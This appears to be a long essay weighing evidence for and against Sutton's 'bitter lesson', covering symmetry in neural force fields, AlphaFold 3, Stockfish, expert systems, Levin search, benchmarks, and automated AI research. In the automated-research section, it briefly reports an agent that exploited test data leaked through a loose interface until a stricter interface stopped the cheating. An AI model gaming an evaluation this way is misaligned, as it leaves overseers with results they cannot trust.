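F sets the starting level of the error, and the scaling exponent γ determines how fast the error falls with compute. If symmetry lowers only F, it gives a lasting head start. If it raises γ, the advantage grows with compute, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts.

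Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict the energy and forces of molecules. All four repeatedly pass information between neighbouring atoms. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Design | What the designers built in | Scaling exponent γ | Extra compute that halves the error |
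|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | about 6 times |

On the fitted curves, the plain network's error is 1.3 times eSEN's at a budget of 10^15 operations and 8 times at 10^18. Equivariant networks often use hardware less efficiently, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also compared the networks by training time, and the ranking was the same. They tried teaching the plain network symmetry by penalising it for asymmetric answers and, in a separate test with 1% of the data, by training it on rotated copies, but neither method changed its exponent.

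These results contradict the idea that building in symmetry only does what more data would do. They also conflict with Sutton's essay, which names symmetries among the things designers should leave out. But they don't prove that symmetry is the cause, because the four designs differ in other ways, such as how many atoms each message takes into account. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that eSEN's exponent improved when they gave it finer geometric features, even though both versions had full rotational symmetry. Something besides symmetry must affect the exponent. They are puzzled by the size of the effect, because rotations have only three degrees of freedom while a molecule of *n* atoms has about 3*n*.

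Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one, as similar in design as possible, to predict the motion of simulated solid objects as they fell and collided. The exponents relating error to compute were 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference within the margin of error. The equivariant transformer's error was about half as large at every compute budget, and the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its own error. Equivariance lowered the error without changing the rate of improvement, so, contrary to the bitter lesson, more compute does not erase its advantage.

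That advantage is theoretical, however, because Brehmer and colleagues counted operations rather than hours. They warn that two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant software was less optimised. Their largest budget was also about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of the time. With little data, an ordinary transformer matched the equivariant one when trained for thousands of passes on rotated copies of the data. The ordinary transformer also had considerable built-in structure. Both models were designed to ignore the order of their inputs and keep solid objects rigid, and the rigidity rule substantially improved results in early tests.

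Defenders of the bitter lesson can reasonably answer that academic budgets are too small to test a claim about the long run. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out ordinary transformers because their training became unstable as they grew, so the comparison lacked the strongest general-purpose rival. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* describes a stronger claim from the vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann, who predicts that learned representations will replace even the explicit position and orientation of a camera, one of the best-established assumptions in computer vision. The issue is still open among researchers who work on molecules. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) lists the choice between better-designed models and more data as one of the field's central tensions.

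Built-in symmetry helped at every scale tested in these two experiments. The evidence that it also makes error fall faster comes from only one of them, and the other, better-controlled experiment didn't show this effect.

### What AlphaFold 3 dropped and kept

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted these shapes far more accurately than earlier programs, relied heavily on knowledge from biology and physics. It compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because amino acids that touch tend to change together as proteins evolve. It represented each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and orientation, and its final stage was designed so that rotating the input would rotate the output in the same way.

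AlphaFold 3 (2024) drops the equivariant final stage. It learns to turn random atom positions into a structure by removing noise step by step, and its developers trained it on randomly rotated structures instead of building in the symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues describe it as one of several influential systems whose developers found no benefit in equivariance. This is the defenders' best case among the sciences, because the designers dropped a symmetry that is exact. The change also made the program more general, which fits Sutton's warning that built-in knowledge complicates a method. Rigid bodies designed for amino acids don't suit DNA or an arbitrary drug molecule, but a method that moves individual atoms can handle all of them.

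The critics can point out that AlphaFold 3 kept some built-in structure. It still compares evolutionary relatives, although that part of the network is smaller, and it still updates its estimate for each pair of amino acids by considering a third, a design that reflects the geometry of triangles. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that experimental scientists have been filling since 1971. Because it dropped other built-in structure, its predictions sometimes contain overlapping atoms or parts of molecules that are mirror images of the correct ones.

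The developers changed the training method, the data and the range of molecules together, so comparing the two versions can't show how much equivariance was worth, but it does show that the best system no longer needed it. No one would have expected that from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents, although predicting a folded shape is a different task from predicting forces.

### Stockfish after AlphaZero

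In 2020, after AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, Stockfish's volunteer developers gave the engine its own tiny neural network, using a design Yu Nasu had invented for shogi.

The network is fast because of a trick that depends on how board games work. Its input lists which piece stands on which square, relative to the king. The first layer adds up one column of weights for each piece on the board:

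h = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the pieces present.

An ordinary move changes only one or two entries in that list, so the engine subtracts the column for the piece's old square and adds the column for its new one instead of recomputing the whole sum. King moves require more changes. Updating the sum this way takes so little computation that Stockfish can still examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. In the main computer championships since then, Stockfish has usually finished ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

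The critics can count this as a win for a hybrid. Its specialised search, full of rules that people devised and tuned for chess, beats the more general method, and its network's input format is specific to the game. If AlphaZero had settled the question in favour of general methods, the engine with less built in should have pulled further ahead as computers got faster.

The defenders can fairly reply that Stockfish's developers, who at first ran the network alongside the hand-written evaluation, deleted the hand-written part in 2024. The evaluation of positions, which took the Deep Blue team most of its time, is now entirely learned. Much of the training data came from Leela, which learned by playing against itself, so the general method supplied a large part of the specialised engine's chess knowledge. People still provide the knowledge of how to search quickly. Sutton would presumably call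 that a "fancy algorithm" that scales, though many of the search rules would be useless in any other game.

### Data that go out of date

If Welling is right, human knowledge should matter most where data are scarce, and data can stay scarce forever if the world keeps changing. Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that the bitter lesson holds for stable domains such as physics and games but reverses in medicine and finance, where old records lose their value as treatments and economies change.

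One of Lukas's tests uses records of 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019. He measured how well two models ranked patients by risk of death, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.954 on its training data and 0.760 on later patients. A simple formula using measurements chosen by experts went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas counts the formula as the winner because its score was more stable.

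But the neural network still ranked the later patients better. Even its worst score, 0.740, was slightly higher than the formula's best. Its drop from 0.954 is probably partly ordinary overfitting, since that score comes from patients it had trained on. Predictable performance is a real advantage, and a hospital might prefer a model that offers it, but this test doesn't support the claim that simple models with expert knowledge "outperform" raw compute. He acknowledges that his wider survey of 15 domains leaves out areas, such as language modelling, where complex models clearly win.

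Defenders of search and learning would retrain the network as conditions change. Lukas answers that labelled data from the new conditions often arrive only after the model has failed. This is a sensible argument for keeping some human knowledge in such systems, and better evidence may support it.

### The software around a model

Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on whether large language models can replace specialised models, and concluded that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated". Large language models seem to have the least built in of any modern system, since one network can handle text, tables and chemical formulas, but researchers still add structure for particular fields. Protein researchers found sequences alone insufficient and added symbols for three-dimensional shape to their models' vocabulary. Chemists attached tools that treat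 molecules as graphs, because models that read formulas as text kept losing track of rings and branches.

Rezaee also asks which part of a system does the computing. When a language model writes a program to analyse a table, the model directs the analysis, but the program does the calculation. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. That experiment is persuasive on its own, but his overall verdict deserves some caution because he selected the papers alone and another rater agreed with his selection only moderately.

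A larger version of the same problem arises with agents, which are language models that act over many steps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so other software, called a harness, has to decide which earlier steps to keep, summarise or drop. A company's model might score 60% on a set of unfamiliar games with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 90% with a harness the company designed for the model.

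Both runs use the same network, so the 30-point gap comes from the software. Crediting the 90% to the model alone is the mistake Brooks described.

The extra software's contribution is less clear. The company's engineers might have built in a good method of keeping notes. Or the company might have trained the model to rely on that kind of note-keeping, in which case the standard harness takes away something the model had learned to use, and 60% understates what learning achieved. Two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Defenders can add that managing notes is useful in almost any long task, which makes it much closer to a general method than to a corner bonus, and that later models may learn to do it themselves.

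Testing successive models with both kinds of harness would help decide this. The standard score should catch up if models learn to manage their own notes, but the gap should persist if engineers have to keep writing new software to get the best from each model. The games would have to be hard enough to keep both scores well below 100%. Otherwise, the gap would shrink simply because the higher score had no room to rise.

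## The case that there is no single stable paradigm

Search and learning might not be a lasting paradigm even if general methods had won every contest so far. AI researchers gave up on general methods once, in the 1970s. Some critics suspect that "search and learning" covers so much that no result could count against it. Others think that chips, benchmarks and shared software determined which methods won, and that different methods could have won under different conditions.

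### The turn to knowledge in the 1970s

Early AI researchers hoped that a few general techniques would be enough. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver with the programmer Cliff Shaw. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduced differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, the program treated removing the obstacle as a new problem and tackled it the same way. A user could switch it from logic to puzzles by supplying a new list of actions and differences. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell later concentrated on the limitations and inflexibility that kept such programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

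In 1971, a progress report on artificial intelligence by Minsky and Papert at MIT included a section on "Uniform procedures vs. Heuristic Knowledge". Six years later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert (1977) wrote that "there has been a shift in paradigm". They said a decade of experience had shown uniform search to be "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems. They contrasted a "power strategy", which seeks a general increase in computational power, with a "knowledge strategy", which seeks better ways to express and use particular facts. They chose the knowledge strategy and said that hardware was not the fundamental difficulty. Sutton draws nearly the same contrast but favors computational power.

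Goldstein and Papert used symbolic integration, the task of finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula, as one of their examples. James Slagle's 1963 program had some basic rules and searched for a way to combine them. Programs based on Joel Moses's 1967 design contained enough knowledge about integration that they didn't need to search. Goldstein and Papert expected programs for understanding language to develop in the same direction.

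Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford reached a similar view by building programs for specialists. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, summed it up as "in the knowledge is the power". His opening example was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease using 55 rules that engineers had drawn from one expert with the help of 100 cases. On 150 new cases, it agreed with the expert roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly the researchers counted agreement. The work took under 50 hours of the expert's time and under ten weeks of engineering. Probably no learning method from 1977 could have competed with that.

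The group's best-known program, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) lists how many candidate structures remained for one molecule with 20 carbon atoms as the designers added knowledge to the program.

| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
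| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that someone could perhaps build a machine with 43 million processors by 1995 to speed up a blind search by the same factor, or could have talked to the chemists in 1965. If compute doubles every 18 months, a 43-million-fold increase takes about 38 years, so in this case knowledge saved a very long wait. The comparison overstates the contribution of knowledge, because the last and largest cut in the number of candidate structures needed measurements from a second instrument as well as rules for interpreting them. A blind search would also have needed some knowledge of chemistry to test each structure against the measurements.

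Defenders of the paradigm can reasonably reply that this history fits the bitter lesson, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then stalls. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) were already complaining of "unrealistic expectations" about programs like PUFF. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that such programs were brittle outside their specialty. A program for skin diseases, for example, might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. They proposed giving programs far more knowledge, including perhaps a few million facts that every reader takes for granted. How a program would acquire all that knowledge was the first question on Goldstein and Papert's list of unsolved problems, and developers eventually answered it by training networks on text. So the knowledge school was arguably right that understanding language takes an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong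 to expect that people would have to put it in themselves.

The programs from Feigenbaum's group also relied on search. He called generating and testing candidates "omnipresent" in the group's experiments. DENDRAL used knowledge of chemistry to determine which candidates were worth generating.

This reply supports the claim that there is a pattern in the results, but not that there is a lasting paradigm. Kuhn's paradigms are frameworks that a community shares, and in the late 1970s much of the AI community shared the opposite one. Before that, search and learning were not a single framework. Researchers who studied learning mostly belonged to a separate field, pattern recognition, and in 1971 the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers that were purely about it. To say that the paradigm has lasted since the 1950s is to attribute a later combination to people who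 would not have recognised it. Most researchers have held this framework for a few decades at most, which is a short time for a paradigm described as lasting.

### Levin's universal search

If DENDRAL counts as search, the term may be too broad to exclude much. The same problem arose in the survey of vision papers, whose instructions listed gradient descent as a search algorithm. A theorem that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973 makes the problem much more serious, because it describes a search method about as general as any could be.

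The method works on any task whose solutions a computer can check. For instance, factoring a large number is hard, but checking the factors only takes multiplication. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Choose a small budget of *t* steps.
2. Take every program *p* of up to log₂ *t* bits and run it for *t* × 2^(−l(p)) steps, where l(p) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the budget and a 20-bit program about a millionth.
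3. Check each output, and stop if one is correct.
4. Otherwise, double *t* and start again.

The programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. This guarantees that the fractions 2^(−l(p)) add up to no more than 1, so a round never costs more than *t*. Now suppose that the best program for the task has *l* bits and takes *t\** steps, including the check. It gets enough time to finish once the budget reaches 2^l × *t\**. Since each budget is double the previous one, all the rounds together cost less than twice the last, which gives

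total time < 2^(l+1) × *t\**.

The budget grows by doubling, so it may overshoot and add another factor of two. The factor in front of *t\** depends on the length of the best program but not on the number you want to factor. *Universal Search* (2003) draws the odd consequence that anyone can already write down a factoring algorithm whose running time is within a constant multiple of the best possible, without knowing what the best algorithm is.

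The constant is impractically large. For a 100-bit program, which holds about as much information as a dozen typed characters, 2^100 is roughly 10^30. If that program needs a million steps, the bound comes to 2.5 × 10^36 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would take about 80 billion years, nearly six times the age of the universe. Each doubling of compute extends the method's reach by one bit, so going from 40-bit to 100-bit programs would take 60 doublings, or 90 years at 18 months each.

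Levin's search method assumes almost nothing about its domain and keeps improving with compute forever, yet it is useless for nearly everything. Generality alone therefore doesn't explain any method's success. Pointing out that AlphaZero searches doesn't explain why it wins at Go, since Levin's method searches too.

*The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) studies whether a better universal method could reduce the exponential dependence on program length to a polynomial one. A combination lock illustrates why this would be hard. A short program that already contains the combination opens the lock at once, while a general method without it has to keep trying numbers. Chedid also describes a method by Marcus Hutter that cuts the multiplying factor to 5, but it has to search through mathematical proofs first, which adds a huge fixed amount of running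 time.

Learning is a more practical way out. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory behind Levin's method, proposed in 1985 that a machine should build new programs out of solutions it has already found. Suppose it has a library of 1,024 old solutions, so that naming one takes 10 bits. If three of them in the right order solve the new problem, the machine needs a program of about 30 bits instead of 100, and the factor falls from 10^30 to about a billion. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, carry this idea over to language models that reason step by step. They show that the largest speed-up training data can give obeys

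log(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the information that the solution *h* and the data *D* have in common. Seventy shared bits would make the search 2^70 times faster, which matches the example of the library. Their result covers only tasks with a reliable checker, a limitation that they acknowledge. They also warn that if time costs nothing, a system can solve such tasks by brute force and learn nothing at all.

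This suggests a falsifiable version of the bitter lesson, in which learning shortens the search quickly enough to make it practical for the problems people care about, and costs less than building in knowledge by hand. But the theory gives no reason to prefer learning as such. In DENDRAL, narrowing 43 million candidates to one takes about 25 bits of information, and those bits shorten the search by the same factor whether they come from a chemist or from training. Learning's advantage is a lower cost per bit, which brings the argument back to Sutton's point that compute is cheap and people are expensive.

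### What would fall outside search and learning

The search-and-learning thesis is broad, but it can still exclude some capabilities. By one reasonable test, a capability falls outside search and learning if people derived it from principles they understand and more compute hardly improves it.

The fast Fourier transform passes this test easily. A Fourier transform takes a signal, such as N sound samples x₀, x₁, and so on, and computes how strongly each of N frequencies is present:

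X_k = Σ xₙ w^(kn), summed over n = 0 to N − 1, where w = e^(−2πi/N).

Computed directly, this takes about N² multiplications, because each of the N frequencies needs all N samples. But you can split the samples into those with even numbers and those with odd numbers and transform each half separately. Call the results E and O. Then, for k from 0 to N/2 − 1,

X_k = E_k + w^k O_k and X_(k+N/2) = E_k − w^k O_k.

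Each pair of half-size results therefore gives two of the answers. Repeatedly splitting the halves reduces the work to around N log₂ N operations. For about a million samples, that is about 50,000 times less work than the direct method. The algorithm doesn't search through candidates or learn from data. Its answer is exact except for rounding, so a faster computer only produces the same answer sooner.

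Marvin Minsky gave a similar example in his *1970 ACM Turing Lecture*. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications. If you split each number in half, an algebraic identity lets you use three half-length multiplications instead of four, and repeating this for the smaller multiplications reduces the total from n² to about n^1.58. If a computer found such an identity by trying millions of formulas, the discovery would come from search, but the multiplication would still work by algebra.

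Defenders of the paradigm can correctly object that no one regards the fast Fourier transform as AI, but what counts as AI has changed in a way that helps their case. Symbolic integration was AI research when Slagle's program searched for its answers. Once programs could do it without searching, it became ordinary mathematical software. If every problem that people learn to solve from principles stops counting as AI, search and learning will dominate whatever remains, whether or not the paradigm is stable.

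A fair test of the thesis has to fix the task in advance. In translation, for example, the thesis would fail if a linguist derived a compact program from a theory of grammar and meaning, and learned systems with a thousand times as much compute could not match it. This is conceivable, and many able people once worked towards it, but it hasn't happened. The thesis is therefore testable, provided that its defenders are willing to name such tasks beforehand.

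Weather models are a harder case for Sutton's claim than the Fourier transform. They rest on physical equations, yet they have improved with more compute for decades. At their core they simulate the air step by step, which is neither search (generating candidates and choosing among them) nor learning (adjusting parameters to fit data). Simulation therefore looks like a third method that scales. Networks trained on past weather have begun to rival these models, so the example may not last, but it is a reason to be wary of claiming that only search and learning scale.

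### Chips, benchmarks and open code

Search and learning may have succeeded partly because they suited the computers of the time. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and graphics chips, which were developed for video games, happened to be very good at this. A method that follows long chains of logical rules, branching at every step, runs much less efficiently on the same chips.

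Hooker's point is a real problem for Sutton's argument, which treats compute as one quantity that gets cheaper. If the cheap kind of compute suits some methods and not others, part of what looks like a general law reflects which chips companies chose to make. But Google and others later designed chips for neural networks, so methods now influence hardware as well as the reverse. Deep Blue's designers also made their own chess chips, and hand-built evaluation still lost out in the long run.

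Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, place more weight on how the field measures progress. They base their history on interviews, archives and computational analysis. Until the late 1980s, they write, AI researchers pursued many theories with large grants and little oversight. After the funding collapsed, the US government reorganised the field around benchmarks, which score methods by their accuracy on a shared set of examples. In their view, deep learning then took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. They call the result a monoculture because, like a single crop, it is very productive and crowds out everything else.

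Benchmarks favour learning because they supply what a learning method needs: examples with correct answers and a score to raise. A program gets no credit for being explainable, economical or consistent with a theory. If those qualities had counted, the knowledge-based programs of the 1970s might have lasted longer, since explaining their own reasoning was one of their selling points.

But Koch and Peterson's history also provides a reply. Knowledge-based AI had years of generous funding and no benchmarks, and it ended in disappointment. The two sociologists say the field made its most dramatic progress after giving up its autonomy, and largely because it did. Benchmarks were also open to hand-built systems. In speech and vision, such systems competed for years before they lost, and accuracy is most of what users want from those tasks.

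In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that machine learning sped up when researchers could easily download each other's data and code and compete on public leaderboards. A good idea could then spread in days, because anyone could rerun the experiment and change one thing. Even if deep learning had not broken through in 2012 or transformers in 2017, he thinks the same practices could still have produced striking progress with "different stars". He notes that competitions of this kind had already brought older methods to human-level performance on fingerprints, faces and voices. He also cites later work showing that a more explainable architecture that used far fewer resources could have matched AlexNet's famous result. Had someone entered it in 2012, funding and thousands of researchers might have gone to that design instead.

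Donoho calls this his opinion, and nobody can rerun the decade to test it. He estimates that the world's total compute has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sharing from that of cheap compute. The leading AI companies have since kept most of their code and data private and continued to improve their systems. This also counts against openness as the main cause, although the companies may have recreated the same easy exchange among their own staff.

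Even if he is right, the methods he thinks could have succeeded instead would still have learned from data. His argument weakens the view that neural networks were bound to win, but it supports the claim that architectures are interchangeable parts of something larger. Hooker's argument and the one about benchmarks are stronger objections, mainly to the forecast that the pattern will continue. If search and learning depend on a certain kind of chip, or on customers who want accuracy and don't ask for reasons, they could lose their lead when those conditions change. Sutton's premise that compute keeps getting cheaper is another such condition.

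A monoculture is also not necessarily a paradigm. *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision* applies Kuhn's stages to that field and concludes that current deep learning methods "cannot fully constitute a paradigm". Kuhn's revolutions follow a crisis, but vision researchers changed course after advances in technology gave them more accurate models. AlexNet labeled more images correctly than earlier systems, but it is doubtful that it explained anything about vision that hand-designed features had failed to explain.

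If AlexNet counts as a paradigm in Masterman's construct sense, then so does the transformer, and so will whatever replaces it. Machine learning would then have a series of paradigms rather than a single lasting one.

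## The case that automated research would strengthen the paradigm

Automated research is AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, from proposing ideas to running and judging the experiments. Some people expect it to vindicate search and learning, because research would become another domain, like Go, where these methods outperform human judgement. Others expect lock-in, because they think automated researchers will learn from existing papers, be rewarded for results on existing benchmarks and so keep to familiar approaches. Lock-in would keep the paradigm in place even if it were wrong, so only vindication would be evidence that it is right.

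### Learning to do the research

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), published the same year as Sutton's essay, made a detailed early case that automated research would vindicate the paradigm. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, observed that most machine learning papers introduce or refine a single building block of intelligence. He listed dozens of these blocks, from convolution to planning, and called the list very partial. He compared the eventual job of fitting them all together to the Apollo programme. He proposed instead building an AI-generating algorithm, made up of three parts, that would learn the blocks and their arrangement for itself.

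1. An outer loop searches for architectures, trying many network layouts and keeping those that learn well.
2. The system also learns how to learn. For example, it can look for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training are enough to master a new task.
3. The system generates its own training environments, in an order that suits what the learner can already do.

Clune considered the last part the hardest and least understood. Self-play gives a Go program steadily better opponents, but no amount of Go will teach it to drive or write poetry, because the game never changes.

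Clune based his argument on a pattern in the field's history. Researchers first program a whole system by hand, then let it learn how to combine hand-made parts, and finally let it learn everything. Computer vision went through all three stages, and Clune expected the design of learning systems to do the same. Architectures found by automated search had already beaten human-designed ones on ImageNet. He also cited Darwinian evolution as proof that a simple algorithm can produce human minds, though it needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". He thought his route was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain and expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term.

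Today's automated researchers are mostly language models, which start with what people have written about machine learning instead of discovering it from scratch. Clune's argument doesn't cover this shortcut. If these systems outperform human researchers, that will be a success for learning, but for learning from human knowledge. Sutton has the same reservation about language models in general.

Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, goes further than Clune. He expects models to rework networks' weights themselves, and thinks they couldn't before because the bitter lesson hadn't yet reached that part of the field. He gives the same explanation for anything else AI can't do, though he admits this is a slight exaggeration. The explanation weakens his argument, because if every failure means "not yet", no failure can count against the lesson, which Lakatos would have called a bad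 sign in a research programme.

### Whether compute can replace taste

When people say that automated research will still need humans, they usually have in mind research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues question whether taste is needed. They gave nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and the agents' best score was far above that of two human researchers. If taste just means picking directions that turn out well, they write, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". An elegant idea may do worse than a plain one, and with enough compute you can try both.

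Suppose a researcher with good taste picks ideas that work one time in five, while a system with poor taste picks ideas that work one time in fifty. After ten experiments each, the researcher has an 89% chance of at least one success and the system has an 18% chance. But if the system can run 200 experiments, its chance rises to 98%. The system needs ten times as many experiments per success on average, but with enough compute it can run them.

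This works only on problems that are easy enough for the available compute. If each experiment has a one in 500 chance of success with taste and one in 5,000 without it, 200 experiments will produce at least one success 33% of the time with taste and 4% without. Each experiment also has to take little compute. In Wen and colleagues' study, each training run took under two hours because the models were small, but no company can run its largest training job 200 times to see which version works. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not adapted the idea well enough.

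The way Wen and colleagues organised the work offers a closer parallel with Sutton's lesson. At first they prescribed a sequence of steps for the agents, from proposing ideas to analysing results. The agents did better with no set workflow, because they could test a doubtful assumption on a small scale before committing to a full run. The team saw this in development runs and didn't check it at full scale, but it looks very much like built-in human knowledge holding a system back. A little human structure still helped, as the agents made faster progress when the researchers gave each of them a different, loosely described direction to start from.

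People also chose the problem and the score, and Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in this kind of research to move to designing evaluations. Jiang, of the company Weco, made a similar point in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). In one of Weco's automated runs, a loosely designed interface leaked the test data to the agent in 13 ways. A stricter interface stopped the cheating completely. Jiang concluded that such design work makes human judgement more valuable, though Weco sells this kind of tool, so he has an interest in saying so. In both cases people handed over the choice of experiments but kept the choice of what counts as success, so the results are at best a partial vindication of search and learning.

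### Why automated researchers might stay on familiar ground

The calculation about 200 experiments assumed that each idea had an independent chance of working. If the ideas are all versions of one idea, they may all fail together. The argument for lock-in starts from the suspicion that automated researchers' ideas will be too similar in this way. A model that learned about research from published papers will tend to propose what those papers propose, and a reward for raising a benchmark score discourages ideas that would lower the score before raising it.

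Clune himself gives one of the best arguments for this worry. He warns that in a hard search, pursuing higher scores can lead away from better solutions and leave the search stuck on a mediocre one. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. He therefore doubted that anyone could reach general AI by defining a measure of intelligence and optimising for it, but most automated research so far does optimise a score.

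Lock-in would preserve search and learning along with the transformer, the current benchmarks and whatever else is common in the papers. Under vindication, a very effective automated researcher might replace the transformer within a year while search and learning continued.

### Human scientists who use AI

The largest study of narrowing looks at human scientists. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 papers that relied on AI methods. They then turned each title and abstract into a point **p** in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far a batch of papers spreads:

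extent = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖, where **c** is the average of the points in the batch.

The distance from the centre of a batch of papers to its most remote paper was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for the others. Papers that cited the same paper also cited one another 22% less when that paper had used AI. But individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as colleagues who didn't.

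Hao and colleagues describe the 4.63% as a shrinking of the topics scientists study, a stronger claim than their comparison supports. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, so they could all be concentrated in a few areas without making science as a whole any narrower. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also left out computer science and mathematics, and most of the AI in their data is older machine learning, not language models.

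Some of the causes would apply to automated research more than others. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, partly blames incentives. In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, he writes that local incentives push scientists to optimise what is already known. An AI agent has no career to protect, and its operator can tell it to work on something unfashionable, but rewards during training could have a similar effect. Hao and colleagues also found that scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. I expect this cause to be no weaker in automated research, because agents need problems with cheap experiments and clear scores.

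Automated researchers could make lock-in worse because they may be copies of one another. Scientists who use the same tool still have different teachers and hunches, whereas copies of one model share everything they learned in training. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that no one had directly tested whether agents doing whole research projects become more alike. Its title calls the agents it studied "methodologically diverse". That is some evidence against lock-in, though varying the method for a given question is easier than finding a new question.

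### Thousands of ideas, few of them different

Experiments on language models' own research ideas are more direct evidence. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language research. The prompt included the titles of the model's earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and new ideas became rarer as the model generated more.

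Yet 79 experts who reviewed ideas without knowing their origin rated the model's as more novel than those of human specialists. The two results are compatible, because an idea can be new to the field even if the model has proposed it 20 times. However, the reviewers' scores were not very consistent, and the model is long out of date. Nobody asked a person for 4,000 ideas on one topic either, so there is no human figure to compare with the 200.

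Later work suggests that the problem didn't end with that model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that language models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models give similar answers, so combining several companies' models may not add much variety. Adding more agents may not help much either. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) analysed over 10,000 research proposals written by groups of agents and estimated how many distinct ideas each set contained. The estimate per agent fell from 1.03 for groups of three to 0.47 for groups of seven, which works out to about 3.1 distinct ideas for three agents and 3.3 for seven.

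Training on results can narrow the ideas further. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues ran a model's ideas as experiments and used reinforcement learning to reward the ones that scored well. The average score rose but the best score didn't, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. Suppose one idea always scores 52, and another scores 45 nine times out of ten and 70 the tenth time. The safe idea has the higher average, 52 against 47.5, so training favours it. But a scientist who only needs one good result would rather run the risky idea many times and keep the 70.

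These failures look fixable. Chen and colleagues blame the way the agents interact, not the models. Groups playing junior researchers produced nearly twice as much variety as groups playing experts from different fields, with slightly lower quality. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into eleven families of method and measured the spread with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. Nine agents on nine different families would give 3.2 bits, while six on one family and three on another would give 0.9. Left to themselves, the agents soon crowded into a few families. Giving each one its own starting direction prevented this and led to a better final result. Anyone who wants results therefore has a reason to keep the agents' ideas varied.

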